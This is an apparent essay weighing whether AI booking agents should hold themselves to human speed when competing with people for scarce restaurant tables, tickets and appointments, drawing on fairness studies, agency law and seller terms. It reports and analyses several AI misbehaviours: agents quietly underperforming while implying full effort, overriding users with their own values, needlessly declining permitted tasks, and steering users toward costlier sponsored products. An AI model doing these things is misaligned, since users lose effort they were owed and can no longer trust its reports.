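In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked 191 adults in the Vancouver area to rank the fairness of three ways a football team could sell scarce tickets to its next game: an auction, a lottery and a queue. Of the respondents, 68% ranked the queue fairest, 28% the lottery and 4% the auction. Three-quarters ranked the auction least fair, 18% the lottery and 7% the queue. Ranking the methods by economic efficiency reverses the order, because an auction gives the tickets to those willing to pay most and queuing wastes time.

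Respondents in 1986 presumably imagined people standing in line. Later research on why people like queues suggests that they would like a queue less if software took the place of some of the fans. UCLA Anderson Review's *Fairness in the Allocation of Scarce Goods and Services* describes six studies by Franklin Shaddy and Anuj Shah. Participants thought a scheme was fair when what buyers had to spend showed how much they wanted or needed the good. Time showed this best, partly because everyone has the same number of hours in a day. Extra payments showed it less well, since the highest bidder may just be richer. Participants particularly disliked schemes that favored celebrities for restaurant tables.

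This is similar to the idea in the argument from effort that waiting shows who is keen. If people accept queues for that reason, they should find a queue less fair once agents do the waiting. This prediction extrapolates from the studies, which did not cover agents. Shaddy and Shah also stress that they measured which schemes people perceive as fair, not which schemes are fair.

Under a human-speed limit, agents would pass up an advantage that the law may allow. Kahneman and colleagues similarly describe fairness as leaving some legal opportunities for gain unused, and they found that this was common in their experiments. In one, 161 Cornell students could each split $20 evenly with an anonymous classmate or keep $18 of it. Although the classmate could not retaliate, 76% chose the even split. In a second round, 74% gave up a dollar to share with someone who had split evenly rather than with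 someone who hadn't.

It is plausible, then, that many principals would accept some restraint for the sake of strangers. But each student knew that the money given up would go to a classmate, while a diner whose agent holds back can't be sure that the table will go to a person rather than a faster agent.

ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports that 69% of more than 2,000 American shoppers would let AI buy something without their approving the individual purchase. In Gartner's (2026) survey of 322 American consumers, only 31% would let AI even narrow their choices of household supplies. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. Willingness to use an agent is a poor guide to views on fairness, because someone may happily use an agent to book a restaurant table and still resent losing one to a stranger's agent.

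### Unequal access and universal use

Two other complaints often accompany the argument from effort, and they call for different remedies.

One argument is about money. OpenAI's dots comes with a $100-a-month subscription, so people who can afford it can use a fast agent to get to the front of the queue. *Markets, Queues, and Taxes* (2019) quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel, who fears that the ethics of the queue is giving way to the ethics of the market, making life harder for "those of modest means". Cheaper agents would ease this worry, and Meta's Muse is already free. But they would not address the argument from effort, because a diner who books by hand would lose to a fast agent whether or not it was free.

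The other complaint is that once everybody has an agent, the agents will wastefully check more and more often for the same few tables. John and Millum acknowledge that first come, first served can set off wasteful races when staking a claim takes effort. To stop such a race, all the agents would have to slow down together, and one agent's restraint would save very little. The argument from effort, by contrast, no longer applies once nobody books by hand, but while many people still do, it gives each agent a reason to hold back even if others don't.

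### When competition itself wrongs people

The dispute so far has been over who may compete and how fast they may act. Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, asks when it is wrong to make people compete at all. Hussain argues that scarcity alone doesn't make people rivals. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney. If the hospital draws lots, neither can do anything to take it from the other, but if it gives the kidney to the winner of a tennis match between them, each can get it only by beating the other.

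Hussain objects to competitions that decide who gets something important and that people can't easily leave, but not to ordinary games or competition in general. The main example is a physics department with two junior professors, each with a 50% chance of a permanent post. At first, each will get a post if their work is good enough. Then the department changes the rules so that only the better of the two can stay. The new rules are no less fair than the old ones, because they favour neither professor and each still has a 50% chance. But each can now succeed only by making the other fail, and so has a powerful reason to disregard the other's hopes. Hussain calls this disregard estrangement, and objects to rules that encourage it even if the two professors remain friends.

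First-come, first-served allocation resembles the tennis match, and a ballot resembles drawing lots. But Hussain's account supports the case for restraint only indirectly. A dinner reservation is not an important good in the relevant sense, and diners can eat elsewhere. Hussain also judges institutions and makes no claim about how people should act within them. The remedy for a wrongful competition is to allocate the good in some other way, or to lower the stakes so that losers still have enough, whereas slower agents would leave the competition in place.

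The number of competitors may matter too. In *The more the merrier*, a talk that builds on Hussain's article, Kendall argues that when four people compete instead of two, each can keep some solidarity with the others. A noon release with hundreds of diners is even further from a two-person contest.

### Fair agents or fair rules

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways for agents to reach fair outcomes. Developers could build an aversion to inequity into the agents, or an outside process could produce fair results whatever the agents' motives.

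A human-speed limit that an agent's maker builds in is a crude version of the first approach. An agent averse to inequity would consider who had gone without, so it might give up a restaurant table to someone who had tried for months to get one, but compete hard against a regular who eats there every week. On a booking page, the agent can't tell these two people apart or even know that they exist. A speed limit is practical because it doesn't need this information, but it helps the regular as much as the person who has never got in.

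Tomašev and colleagues develop the outside process in more detail. In one of their examples, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. They could bid for it in a special currency, and the assistant that gave way would receive some of that currency to spend on something its user cared about more. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the paper suggests giving every user the same starting amount. The result should pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

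Suppose a city's restaurants gave each diner 100 points a month to bid on tables. One diner might spend 90 on an anniversary dinner, and another 15 on each of six ordinary evenings. Reaction time would no longer matter. Bids would show how much people wanted a table, as the effort of queuing is supposed to, and people with high incomes would get no extra points.

Tomašev and colleagues concede that the scheme would need some additional arrangement for people who don't have agents or don't want agents to bid for them. These people book by hand, and the fairness argument is mainly about them. Equal budgets might not make the agents equal either, because more capable ones may bid more cleverly. In preliminary studies that the paper cites, more capable assistants already negotiate better deals for their users.

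### Whether an unfair race is worth preserving

The case for restraint assumes that first come, first served was worth protecting when all the buyers were human, which critics of the rule doubt. Norman Daniels, writing about medical care, argues that it favours patients who are better off and better educated. Govind Persad and colleagues argue that it allows wealth, power and connections to determine who is served, and they too prefer lotteries. John and Millum, who defend the rule, quote both criticisms and grant that they are sometimes right.

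The objection carries over easily to booking sites. A noon release suits people who work at a desk, have a fast connection and know that tables appear at noon, but it is hard on many disabled or time-poor diners. Diners also vary greatly in persistence. A devoted diner who reloads the page every minute all day checks hundreds of times as often as one who looks twice. Instinct's reported hourly pace, kept up around the clock, would be only five times the devoted diner's total. If the gap between two people is acceptable, it is hard to see why the smaller gap between a person and a machine is not.

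Critics object that not everyone can give up a whole day for those checks, as the devoted diner did. This objection still holds if a defender answers that anyone with a free day could have done the same. Participants in Shaddy and Shah's research rated a food assistance scheme as less fair when they learned that some applicants had jobs during the hours when they were supposed to apply in person, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

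A better answer is that people can owe each other fair play even in an imperfect queue. John and Millum require only that the system be "sufficiently just". They set no exact threshold, but more unfairness is surely acceptable in allocating dinners than in allocating organs. They also favour fixes, such as extra support for people who know less about the system, or virtual queues for those who find it hard to stand in line. A fast agent would be such a fix if it went to the people whom the old race disadvantaged. At $100 a month, or by invitation only, it is more likely to go to people who were already doing well, though a free one might reach more of the disadvantaged.

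John and Millum argue that people must join a queue in the order in which they decided to join it, so that their fixed characteristics don't affect their place. Their example is hospital patients who can each press a button to call a nurse as soon as they want help. By this standard, someone who asked an agent for a table three weeks ago has a better claim than someone who happens to reload the page just after a cancellation. But agents watching the same restaurant separately don't preserve that order either, because the table goes to whichever checks next, regardless of who asked first. To preserve it, the restaurant would have to keep a waiting list.

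Limiting agents to human speed has some value in first-come, first-served sales where buyers have similar claims and most could realistically compete, because it keeps those buyers in contention. It has much less value where most people were already shut out before agents took part. In those sales, restraint might even do harm by making a bad system bearable enough for the seller to keep.

### Restaurant tables, driving tests and medical appointments

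The argument from effort applies well to restaurant tables. Diners have roughly equal claims, and the restaurant can't easily find out who would enjoy the meal most. John and Millum think first come, first served works best under these conditions, and willingness to keep trying is a reasonable clue to who cares. Custom also supports protecting the line in cases like this. *Cutting in Lines* (2016) reports that people often let a late traveller through at airport security but aggressively stop anyone who cuts into a line for a limited-time show or a rationed product. The stakes are low, though, because each person who loses a table to an agent loses one dinner.

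A driving test matters more, because a learner may need a licence for work. Learners can usually take the test only with the official examiners, so Hussain's worry about important goods that buyers can't get elsewhere is somewhat persuasive here. Effort is also a poor way to choose among learners, because nearly all of them want a test soon.

Waiting time would be a better basis, and an example that John and Millum give for organ transplants shows why. In a version adapted to driving tests, two learners apply on each of three days, and one test slot comes free every day. If the slots go out in order of application, the six learners wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If an agent instead takes the third day's slot for a learner who applied that day, that learner waits 0 days instead of 2, and the learner who was next in line waits 3 days instead of 1.

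The learners wait nine days in total either way, but the agent makes their waits less equal. The squared differences from the average wait of 1.5 days add up to 9.5 instead of 5.5. The agent has only moved two days of waiting from one learner to another, without creating any extra tests. Holding it to human speed would make this happen less often, but a slot would still go to whoever happened to be looking. To get the slot to the learner who has waited longest, the testing authority would have to offer it to that learner directly.

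For medical appointments, need should matter more than speed or effort. The psychologist Nick Haslam explains in Pursuit's *Now we know* that people in emergency rooms generally don't mind when someone with a worse injury goes ahead of them. *Cutting in Lines* describes a well-known pediatrician in Haifa who put up a sign asking patients to let urgent cases go first. Wilkinson and Pugh (2021) conclude in *Covid vaccines is it wrong to jump the queue* that jumping a medical queue is not always wrong, but they worry that public figures who do it may undermine trust in the system.

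An agent that books a cancelled medical appointment within a second may do good if its user has found a worrying lump, but it may do harm if the user wants a routine check and a sicker patient was also looking. A human-speed limit would slow the agent equally in both cases. That delay is hard to justify for the user with the lump. In the routine case, fairness would mean leaving the appointment for the sicker patient, whatever the agent's speed.

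## The case for speed: the agent's duty to its user

Opponents of self-imposed speed limits argue that an agent owes its user every lawful effort. In their view, an agent that deliberately checks for reservations less often than it could is putting strangers' dinners ahead of its user's. If fast agents put people who book by hand at a disadvantage, the restaurant or the legislature can change the rules, but the agent should not invent a stricter rule of its own.

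### What agency law asks of human agents

The law already has rules for people who act for others, from stockbrokers to an assistant on an errand. In the United States, the standard summary of these rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2006. An agency relationship begins when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under their control. The *Restatement* treats this relationship as fiduciary, meaning that the agent must act for the principal's benefit.

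Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain an agent's duties to its principal. Loyalty requires the agent to put the principal's interests ahead of its own. Care requires the diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more from an agent with special skills. Obedience requires the agent to stay within the authority the principal has given it.

None of these duties quite requires an agent to make every lawful effort for the principal. Loyalty comes closest, because it requires everything the agent does for the principal to be for the principal's benefit. But it is mainly meant to stop agents from profiting at the principal's expense, and an agent that gives up a table out of fairness to other diners gains nothing by it.

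The duty of care depends on what other agents do. If most booking agents checked a restaurant's page every ten minutes, one that did the same would be diligent enough. An industry-wide human-speed limit would therefore lower the standard, but an agent that slowed down alone would fall below the current one. The law also expects more care from skilled agents, which counts against slowing down. Noah Shinn has promoted an agent's ability to check a restaurant's site every five seconds, and a customer who signed up to Instinct for that could reasonably expect it.

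Obedience matters most when instructions are vague, as they usually are. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant probably has the authority to choose FedEx, because authority depends on what an agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted, and the boss stressed urgency and left the method open.

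The investor who asked Instinct for dinner at 4 Charles Prime Rib also left the method open. He would presumably have been happy with frequent checks, but it is hard to believe he would have agreed to one every 0.4 seconds had he known he could lose his Resy account. Agents must also avoid conduct that may harm the principal's enterprise. Loyalty to the user is therefore itself a reason to slow down wherever speed could get the user banned. That reason disappears if the site doesn't mind the speed or can't detect it, but fairness to other diners would still be a reason to slow down.

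The agent's duties also have limits. An agent only has to follow lawful instructions, and is still liable for wrongfully injuring someone on the principal's orders. Since American law bans software that gets around ticket sellers' purchase limits, "every lawful effort" covers less when an agent buys concert tickets than when it books a restaurant table. Agency law also protects third parties, but mainly those who deal with the agent. For example, if an agent hides that it is buying for someone else, the seller can hold the agent itself to the contract. In a restaurant booking, the third parties are the restaurant and its booking site. Other diners who wanted the table have no dealings with the agent, and agency law gives them no claim against it.

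### Whether software owes the same duties

None of these duties currently binds an AI agent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational AI has no fiduciary duty to its user. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, explains that courts are unlikely to create one because the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and because software has no assets to pay damages. The company behind the AI does not easily qualify as the user's agent either, because an agency relationship requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions.

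Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore see agency law as a template for legislation. They would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with finance and health care, where similar duties already exist. The duty would presumably reach restaurant bookings late, if at all. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, want to extend the fiduciary duties of human agents to AI agents more generally. Their example is an AI travel agent that must find the cheapest suitable flight instead of the one that earns its maker the biggest kickback.

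Kickbacks and hidden commissions are the main worry in most of this work. A draft bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would similarly prohibit agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. A human-speed limit would instead disadvantage the user to benefit strangers. It would resemble a kickback only if the provider adopted it to save money on computing and claimed the reason was fairness.

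Desai and Riedl describe a case similar to a human-speed limit. A user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300, because the more expensive shop is committed to ending animal cruelty and the agent's training favours that cause. The purchase is within budget, but the user has unknowingly paid an extra $50 for the agent's values. Desai and Riedl consider this disloyal and want developers to train agents to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless. An agent that quietly gives up restaurant tables out of concern for other diners treats its user in much the same way.

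They also want loyal agents to keep their safeguards against harming society. Whether an agent is disloyal when it limits its speed therefore depends partly on whether beating another diner to a table harms society, and agency law does not answer that question.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, counts an agent as loyal if it never commits its user to terms worse than the user's limit. It separately measures how far the agent beats that limit and how diligent it is, meaning whether it pursues the available remedies when an institution stonewalls. By this modest definition of loyalty, a slow booking agent could be perfectly loyal as long as it never booked a table at an hour its user had ruled out.

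### Gains from sellers and gains from other buyers

*Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, makes a broad case for strong purchasing agents. Investors have long had brokers, and about 90% of American homebuyers now have their own estate agent, but nobody hires a person to save a few dollars on groceries. Software makes such help affordable. In an experiment the article describes, fees that appeared late in checkout led people to overpay for gift cards by as much as 13%. Advice from a digital agent, with a link to a better deal, cut the average overcharge by about half.

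The article connects these savings to inequality. The richest fifth of American households own more than 85% of corporate shares, while the rest do most of the consumer spending. Overcharging therefore tends to move money from poorer households to richer ones, and an agent that resists overcharging moves some of it back.

Those gains come from sellers. When an agent beats a person to a restaurant table, the gain comes from another diner, and the restaurant earns about the same either way. *Consumer Agents* answers three criticisms of its proposals: that they overextend government, rely on profit-seeking companies and rest on thin evidence. None concerns harm to rival buyers. That omission is reasonable for agents that compare prices, because one shopper's discount rarely harms another shopper. But the case for powerful consumer agents does not apply unchanged when buyers compete for ten tables.

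### Mill on disappointed competitors

A defender of speed can still say that the losing diner was disappointed but not wronged. John Stuart Mill gives the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Whoever wins a competitive examination, or succeeds in an overcrowded profession, benefits from other people's loss, but Mill holds that the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this kind of suffering. He thinks society should step in only when allowing the winner's methods would be against the general interest, and he lists those methods as "fraud or treachery, and force".

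Checking a page every five seconds is none of these. An agent can commit fraud in other ways, such as booking under invented names or ticking a box to confirm that it is human. Logging in with the user's own password is a harder case because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note, the agent then appears to the site as the user. Agency law encourages agents to disclose whom they act for but doesn't require it. Desai and Riedl would build disclosure into AI agents anyway, partly so that restaurants could turn away agents whose behavior they disliked. If an agent says what it is and the restaurant still lets it in, the agent isn't deceiving anyone by acting quickly.

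Mill's reason for tolerating these losses is less convincing here than in his examples. He thought mankind was better off when people pursued their aims undeterred by their rivals' disappointment. An examination gives candidates a reason to study, and competition between shops can lower prices. But checking faster for a cancelled table doesn't create another table. It may occasionally fill one that would have stayed empty, which helps the restaurant, but when hundreds of people are waiting, someone would usually have taken the table within the hour.

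Mill's argument therefore supports the claim that the agent wrongs no one more strongly than the claim that competing on speed is worthwhile. He judges competition by the general interest, so if competing on speed wastes effort and produces nothing, his test could justify a rule against it. Until such a rule exists, a diner who loses to a fast and honest agent can fairly complain about the system but not about the agent's user.

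### The assistant who reloads the page all morning

An executive may ask a human assistant to spend the morning reloading a restaurant's booking page. Other diners may envy the executive, but few people would say that the assistant should reload the page less often for their sake. If this is acceptable for an assistant, it seems acceptable for software too.

AI agents cost less than human assistants. At $25 an hour, four hours of a human assistant's time cost $100, so even people with assistants would use them for this only on special occasions. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents, that agents can persist through repeated failures and monitor a task for longer at much lower cost than people. Many more people can therefore afford to have an agent watch the page.

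A service that was acceptable when only executives had it does not become unacceptable because schoolteachers can have it too. If anything, the lower price removes the objection that the service favours the rich.

Scale is a better reason for concern. One agent reloading a page barely affects anyone else's chances, but a thousand doing so leave people who book by hand with almost no chance. Shahidi and colleagues warn that using agents can be rational for each person and still produce a poor result overall. Yet when the harm comes only from the number of agents, it is hard to blame any one user. If 999 agents are already watching, the thousandth barely changes the odds for people booking by hand, so its user would not help them by dropping out. The sensible response is a rule that applies to everybody.

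Defenders of the comparison also tend to overlook that the assistant works at human speed. An assistant who reloads a page once a minute makes 240 checks in four hours, while an agent that checks every five seconds makes 2,880. The speed people accept from an assistant is therefore close to what a human-speed limit would allow an agent, and the comparison can't by itself justify checking twelve times as often.

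Three human assistants working in shifts could watch a restaurant's booking page around the clock for $600 a day. Hardly anyone would pay that for dinner, but nobody would think that someone who did was wronging other diners. This counts against the part of the limit that would make agents stop at night.

### Buyers who already lose the race

Fairness can also be an argument for using agents, because first-come, first-served booking already shuts many people out. A nurse on a ward can't look at a phone at noon when the tables appear. Someone who uses a screen reader, which reads a web page aloud, may need longer to find the right button. Other people type slowly. Suppose a booking form asks for a name, a phone number and an email address, totalling 40 characters. At the typing speeds in Kieras's model, an expert needs 4.8 seconds and someone unfamiliar with a keyboard needs 48. The 43-second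 difference is several times as long as a practised diner needs for the whole checkout when it requires no typing.

An agent can remove these disadvantages. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to give every user something like the negotiating power of a person who makes such deals often. In a race for tables, the equivalent would be for the nurse's agent to be as available and as fast as the best-placed human diner.

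That argument supports having an agent, but it only partly supports having a fast one. An agent that takes 7.5 seconds over three clicks and checks every ten minutes already puts the nurse level with a practised diner who has a desk job. Checking every 0.4 seconds would put the nurse, and everyone else with the same agent, far ahead of that diner. Extra time in an examination is similarly meant to offset a candidate's disadvantage, not to guarantee the top mark.

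The argument is stronger once other people's agents are fast. A disabled diner whose agent keeps to human speed would still lose out, now to able-bodied people whose agents aren't limited this way.

How much agents increase equality depends on who has them. OpenAI's dots requires a subscription that costs $1,200 a year, which is much less than an assistant's salary but a lot for people on low incomes, among whom disabled people are overrepresented. A subscriber who used dots only to book one hard-to-get table a month would pay $100 per table. That is still less than Appointment Trader's claimed average of $172, so even the paid agent makes scarce tables available to more people than resale does.

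Free agents reach more people, but they need another source of revenue. According to *Consumer Agents*, shopping tools tend to rely on commissions and advertising, which give their makers a reason to favour sellers who pay. Owens and Law cite research from the University of Washington and Princeton in which most of the AI models tested steered users toward costlier sponsored products, even when an identical product was half the price. A low-income user might therefore get an agent that is fast but not especially loyal. Makers could also offer a slow free version and a fast paid one, which would undo most of the equality argument and leave people who book by hand no better off.

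### What AI developers publish about effort and other people

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these apply to the dispute more directly than agency law does. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, sets out the values the company wants them to have.

Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals, on whose behalf it acts, from other people whose interests should still carry weight. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side but should not represent its interests. If the same approach applies to a booking, Claude should not lie to a restaurant or disregard other diners entirely, but it has no duty to win them a fair share of the tables. This supports the case for speed, but only by analogy. Unlike the other side in a negotiation, a rival diner never meets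 the agent and can't refuse the deal.

Anthropic also generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, including when Claude must weigh possible harms, and a numerical speed limit is a fixed rule. But Anthropic accepts that rules make more sense where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Both conditions plausibly hold for scarce goods. An agent booking a restaurant table can't see who else wants it, and if it made exceptions for deserving cases such as anniversaries, users would soon learn to claim them falsely.

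Anthropic's document is more definite about effort. If Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. The document uses the term "deceptive sandbagging" for deliberately giving a worse result while implying that it is the best available. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must not hide that it is declining. Under these passages, Claude could limit itself to human speed as long as it told the user.

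A business that builds a product on Claude, which Anthropic calls an operator, can restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. A booking company could therefore cap its agent at six checks an hour, but if a user asked for constant monitoring, the agent would have to say it couldn't provide it.

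OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. As Desai and Riedl describe the February 2025 version, a model should obey the platform first, then the product's developer, then the user, and then the document's other guidelines. In one example, a developer has set up an assistant for a shop called Acme. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant declines and offers something similar from Acme. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an assistant, if it could also act, would legally be Acme's agent and not the customer's.

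Under that ranking, a developer's speed limit would override a user's demand to go faster. The ranking does not settle how hard an agent should compete with outsiders when nobody has given it a limit. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, so the 2025 ranking can't show what dots should do today.

The order of command illustrates a wider problem with the idea that an agent simply works for its user. The agent's maker is usually in the background, with its own instructions and interests. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such hidden principals. A company that quietly sets its agents' pace is arguably a hidden principal, whether it makes the agents slower than users want or, as with Instinct, faster than is good for users' accounts.

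### Restraint with and without the user's knowledge

Two agents may check a restaurant's page equally often but differ in how honest they are with their users. Asked for a table on Saturday, one agent says that it will check every ten minutes until 11 p.m. and that a faster tool might do better. Its user can accept this, reload the page by hand as well, or go to another company. The other agent makes the same checks but promises to do everything it can, then reports on Friday night that no tables came up. Its user wrongly believes that it did everything it could, and so has no reason to try anything else.

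The second agent fails its user even if its restraint is admirable, because the user loses out from its generosity and never agreed to it. The first agent is plausibly loyal. Agency law lets a principal consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duties, and people regularly hire help on limited terms, such as a lawyer who will draft a contract but not go to court. If the user knows the terms, an agent that keeps to human speed is just a less powerful product.

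The disclosure has to state in advance how often the agent checks, because the user can't judge the risk otherwise. An agent that checks every ten minutes can miss a restaurant table that appears at 3:02 and is gone by 3:04, and it can't report the miss afterwards because it never saw the table. A statement in the terms of service such as "We use our agents responsibly" would not be enough.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure can do much by itself, because it works only for consumers who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. Their concern is conflicts of interest, which are hard to judge from outside. A checking interval is easier to understand, and a diner who dislikes it can at least reload the page. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* suggests standard labels for shopping agents. These would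 list such things as the sources an agent consults and the sellers it favours, and outside auditors would verify them. The checking interval could go on the same label.

Disclosure also exposes a company that presents cost-cutting as ethics. If the company says it limits agents to six checks an hour out of fairness, users can ask why the limit also applies to a half-empty restaurant.

### A slow default that the user can change

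One compromise is to start every agent at human speed and let the user raise the limit. People who don't care much would leave the setting alone, and others could choose for themselves.

This arrangement benefits the user. In the 4 Charles case, a slow default with a warning on the switch would have let the investor decide whether to risk his account, and his agent would not have had to guess whether it was authorized to go faster. Users also know things the agent doesn't, so a patient with a worrying lump could turn the speed up for that search alone.

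Asking the user before speeding up would also fit how Anthropic treats defaults. Claude should be more cautious about requests to unlock behaviour than about requests to be more conservative, so it could slow down whenever a user asked but look more closely before speeding up. Still, an agent that queried every such request would become tiresome. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, which tests AI agents against legal duties in 47 invented scenarios, found that a model sometimes declined tasks it had permission to do because of needless worries about authorization. An agent could reasonably ask for consent once at the start of a search, but asking before every check would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

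A faster setting helps the user by reducing other people's chances. Suppose eleven diners want the same cancelled table, each has an agent that checks every ten minutes, and nobody else is looking. Each has a 9% chance of seeing it first. If one switches to checking every 18 seconds, the formula for the odds of seeing a table first gives that diner an 86% chance and the other ten about 1.4% each. Each diner therefore has a strong reason to switch, but once all eleven have done so, their chances are back to 9%, with 33 times as many checks.

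Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within the user's "own life and purview". That clearly includes how much to spend on dinner and whether to risk a Resy account, but it is less clear that it includes how far to reduce ten other people's chances of getting the table. People tend to be lenient when judging their own case, and those most likely to find the switch are confident users who badly want the table.

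Offering the switch is still acceptable. While the seller has no rule on speed and other agents can go as fast as they like, a user who turns it on is competing within the existing rules, and an agent that refused would mostly just let someone else's agent get the table. But a default that each user can override protects human buyers only from the users who care least about winning. Protecting them from the other users requires a limit set by someone who can apply it to every agent at once.

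## The case for letting sellers set the rules

A seller can set a speed limit for purchasing agents. A restaurant, for example, can tell every diner, and every diner's software, how it will allocate its tables. On this view, an agent should find out what the seller allows, keep to it and add no restrictions of its own. It could do as much for its user as those rules allow, and the seller would be responsible for fairness among buyers.

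### Ownership, knowledge and reach

A restaurant wrongs nobody by keeping its best table for a regular or for the chef's sister. Discrimination law forbids turning people away for certain reasons, but an owner who is otherwise free to choose guests can also choose to seat whoever books fastest, or to refuse bookings made by software.

The restaurant also knows its customers better than an agent does. An agent that sees one free table on a booking page can't tell how many people want it, while the restaurant knows how quickly its Saturdays fill. If the agent holds back because it wrongly guesses that others want the table, the table may stay empty, which helps no other diner and costs the restaurant money.

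The best of the three arguments is that a seller can bind all buyers at once, while an agent's maker can slow only its own agents. Users tend to abandon a limit they can switch off, because any one diner gains by checking more often. If the booking site refuses more than six checks an hour from any account, nobody gains by trying.

All this gives an agent good reason to obey the rules a seller posts. It gives less support to the idea that the agent should add no limits of its own, since an agent can follow every posted rule and still be inconsiderate. An agent's own speed limit would override the seller only if the seller had thought about how fast agents should go and chosen a different pace, which few sellers seem to have done.

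### Which agents sellers admit

Most of the large companies that wrote rules for agents in 2026 decided which agents may come in and set no speed.

Resy, for example, does not allow outside bots but does allow bookings through the AI assistants Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Resy*, a page where users can connect Claude to the booking site, says diners can check availability and secure a table "in seconds" and mentions no limit on how often the assistant may look. Resy could impose a limit, because the requests go through a connection it has approved, but its rules distinguish Claude from Instinct by whether Resy has agreed to the access, not by how fast they work.

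eBay has long barred robots and other "automated means" that lack its permission. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, sets that clause beside the version that took effect on February 20, which also names buy-for-me agents and any process that tries to place orders without human review. Human review would work as a rough speed limit, since an agent that has to wait for its user's approval can't order faster than the user answers. But eBay gives unreviewed orders only as an example of what it bans, so an agent that asks its user first still needs permission.

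eBay does react to speed in practice. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) describes a software engineer, Alex Wennerberg, who was trying out Instinct in October when more than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay profile in quick succession. eBay assumed that someone had broken in, removed the listings and locked the account. The agent clause contains no figure that would have told Wennerberg how fast was too fast.

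Amazon mentions human speed only to stop agents from imitating it. Its conditions of use, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, require an agent to give its name in every request and to stay away once Amazon has asked it to. They also forbid an agent from hiding what it is, for instance by "mimicking the speed or pattern of human keystrokes". An agent that slowed down to pass for a person would break this rule, but because the rule is about concealment, an agent that slowed down for the sake of fairness and still gave its name presumably would not. A maker that adopts a human-speed limit should therefore have its agents identify themselves, or Amazon may mistake the limit for an attempt to hide.

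Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) allow only agents that both the customer and Target have approved, and treat whatever an approved agent buys within its permissions as the customer's own purchase. According to Digiday, Target made the change ahead of a partnership with Google's Gemini. United Airlines has prohibited outside AI assistants from tasks such as booking flights, saying that automated actions might breach federal aviation and transportation rules. Walmart plans to let Meta's Muse shop in its store within boundaries Walmart has set. Walmart's *Terms and Conditions* for software developers also reserve the company's right to limit the number of transactions at any time, but do not specify a number.

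Other sellers limit quantity. OpenTable lets a diner hold only one reservation per meal time and forbids resale. It has separate programs for concierges and administrative assistants who book for several people. An agent could check a page thousands of times for one dinner without breaking the reservation limit or the resale ban.

### Ticketmaster's numbers

Ticketmaster is an exception, because its terms of use have included numerical speed limits for years. They forbid a visitor to refresh a ticketing page more than once in any three seconds, to request more than 1,000 pages in 24 hours, or to try to reserve tickets more than 800 times in the same period. The daily caps apply to a visitor acting alone or with a group, which would help stop a company from pooling page checks from many agents.

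These figures are close to a human-speed limit. The devoted diner's 960 reloads a day would fall just under the daily cap. A visitor who refreshes every three seconds would reach the cap in 50 minutes, so the limits allow a burst when sales open but not one that lasts all day. Instinct's reported pace on Resy, 200 requests an hour, would exceed the cap after five hours, and its checks every 0.4 seconds would break the three-second rule immediately.

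Ticketmaster sets no minimum reaction time, so a buyer who loads the page at a permitted moment may click as fast as possible. Its terms also prohibit automated tools for buying tickets, so the figures would matter to an agent only if Ticketmaster first allowed it to buy. For high-demand sales, the company relies more on a virtual waiting room, which admits people in random order.

Some sellers' rules don't limit how fast an approved agent can act, so they don't protect people who book by hand. A diner using Claude could beat them to a table on Resy, just as a diner using Instinct might have. If sellers had weighed the interests of human buyers and decided to let approved agents go at full speed, an agent could rely on that decision. But they were probably thinking about security and commercial partnerships when they wrote these terms.

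### Restaurants that prefer the telephone

Some British restaurateurs are increasingly taking reservations by phone instead of online to protect themselves from agents, according to The Insider's summary of a Guardian report published in late November 2026, the week Meta launched Muse in Britain. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) also describes British operators struggling with automated requests.

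Dave Strauss, a co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from 11 every morning. Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026), a Hungarian account of the Guardian's report, quotes him as saying he would get rid of online booking if he could. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand and two other London restaurants, said guests would find it much easier to get a table by calling.

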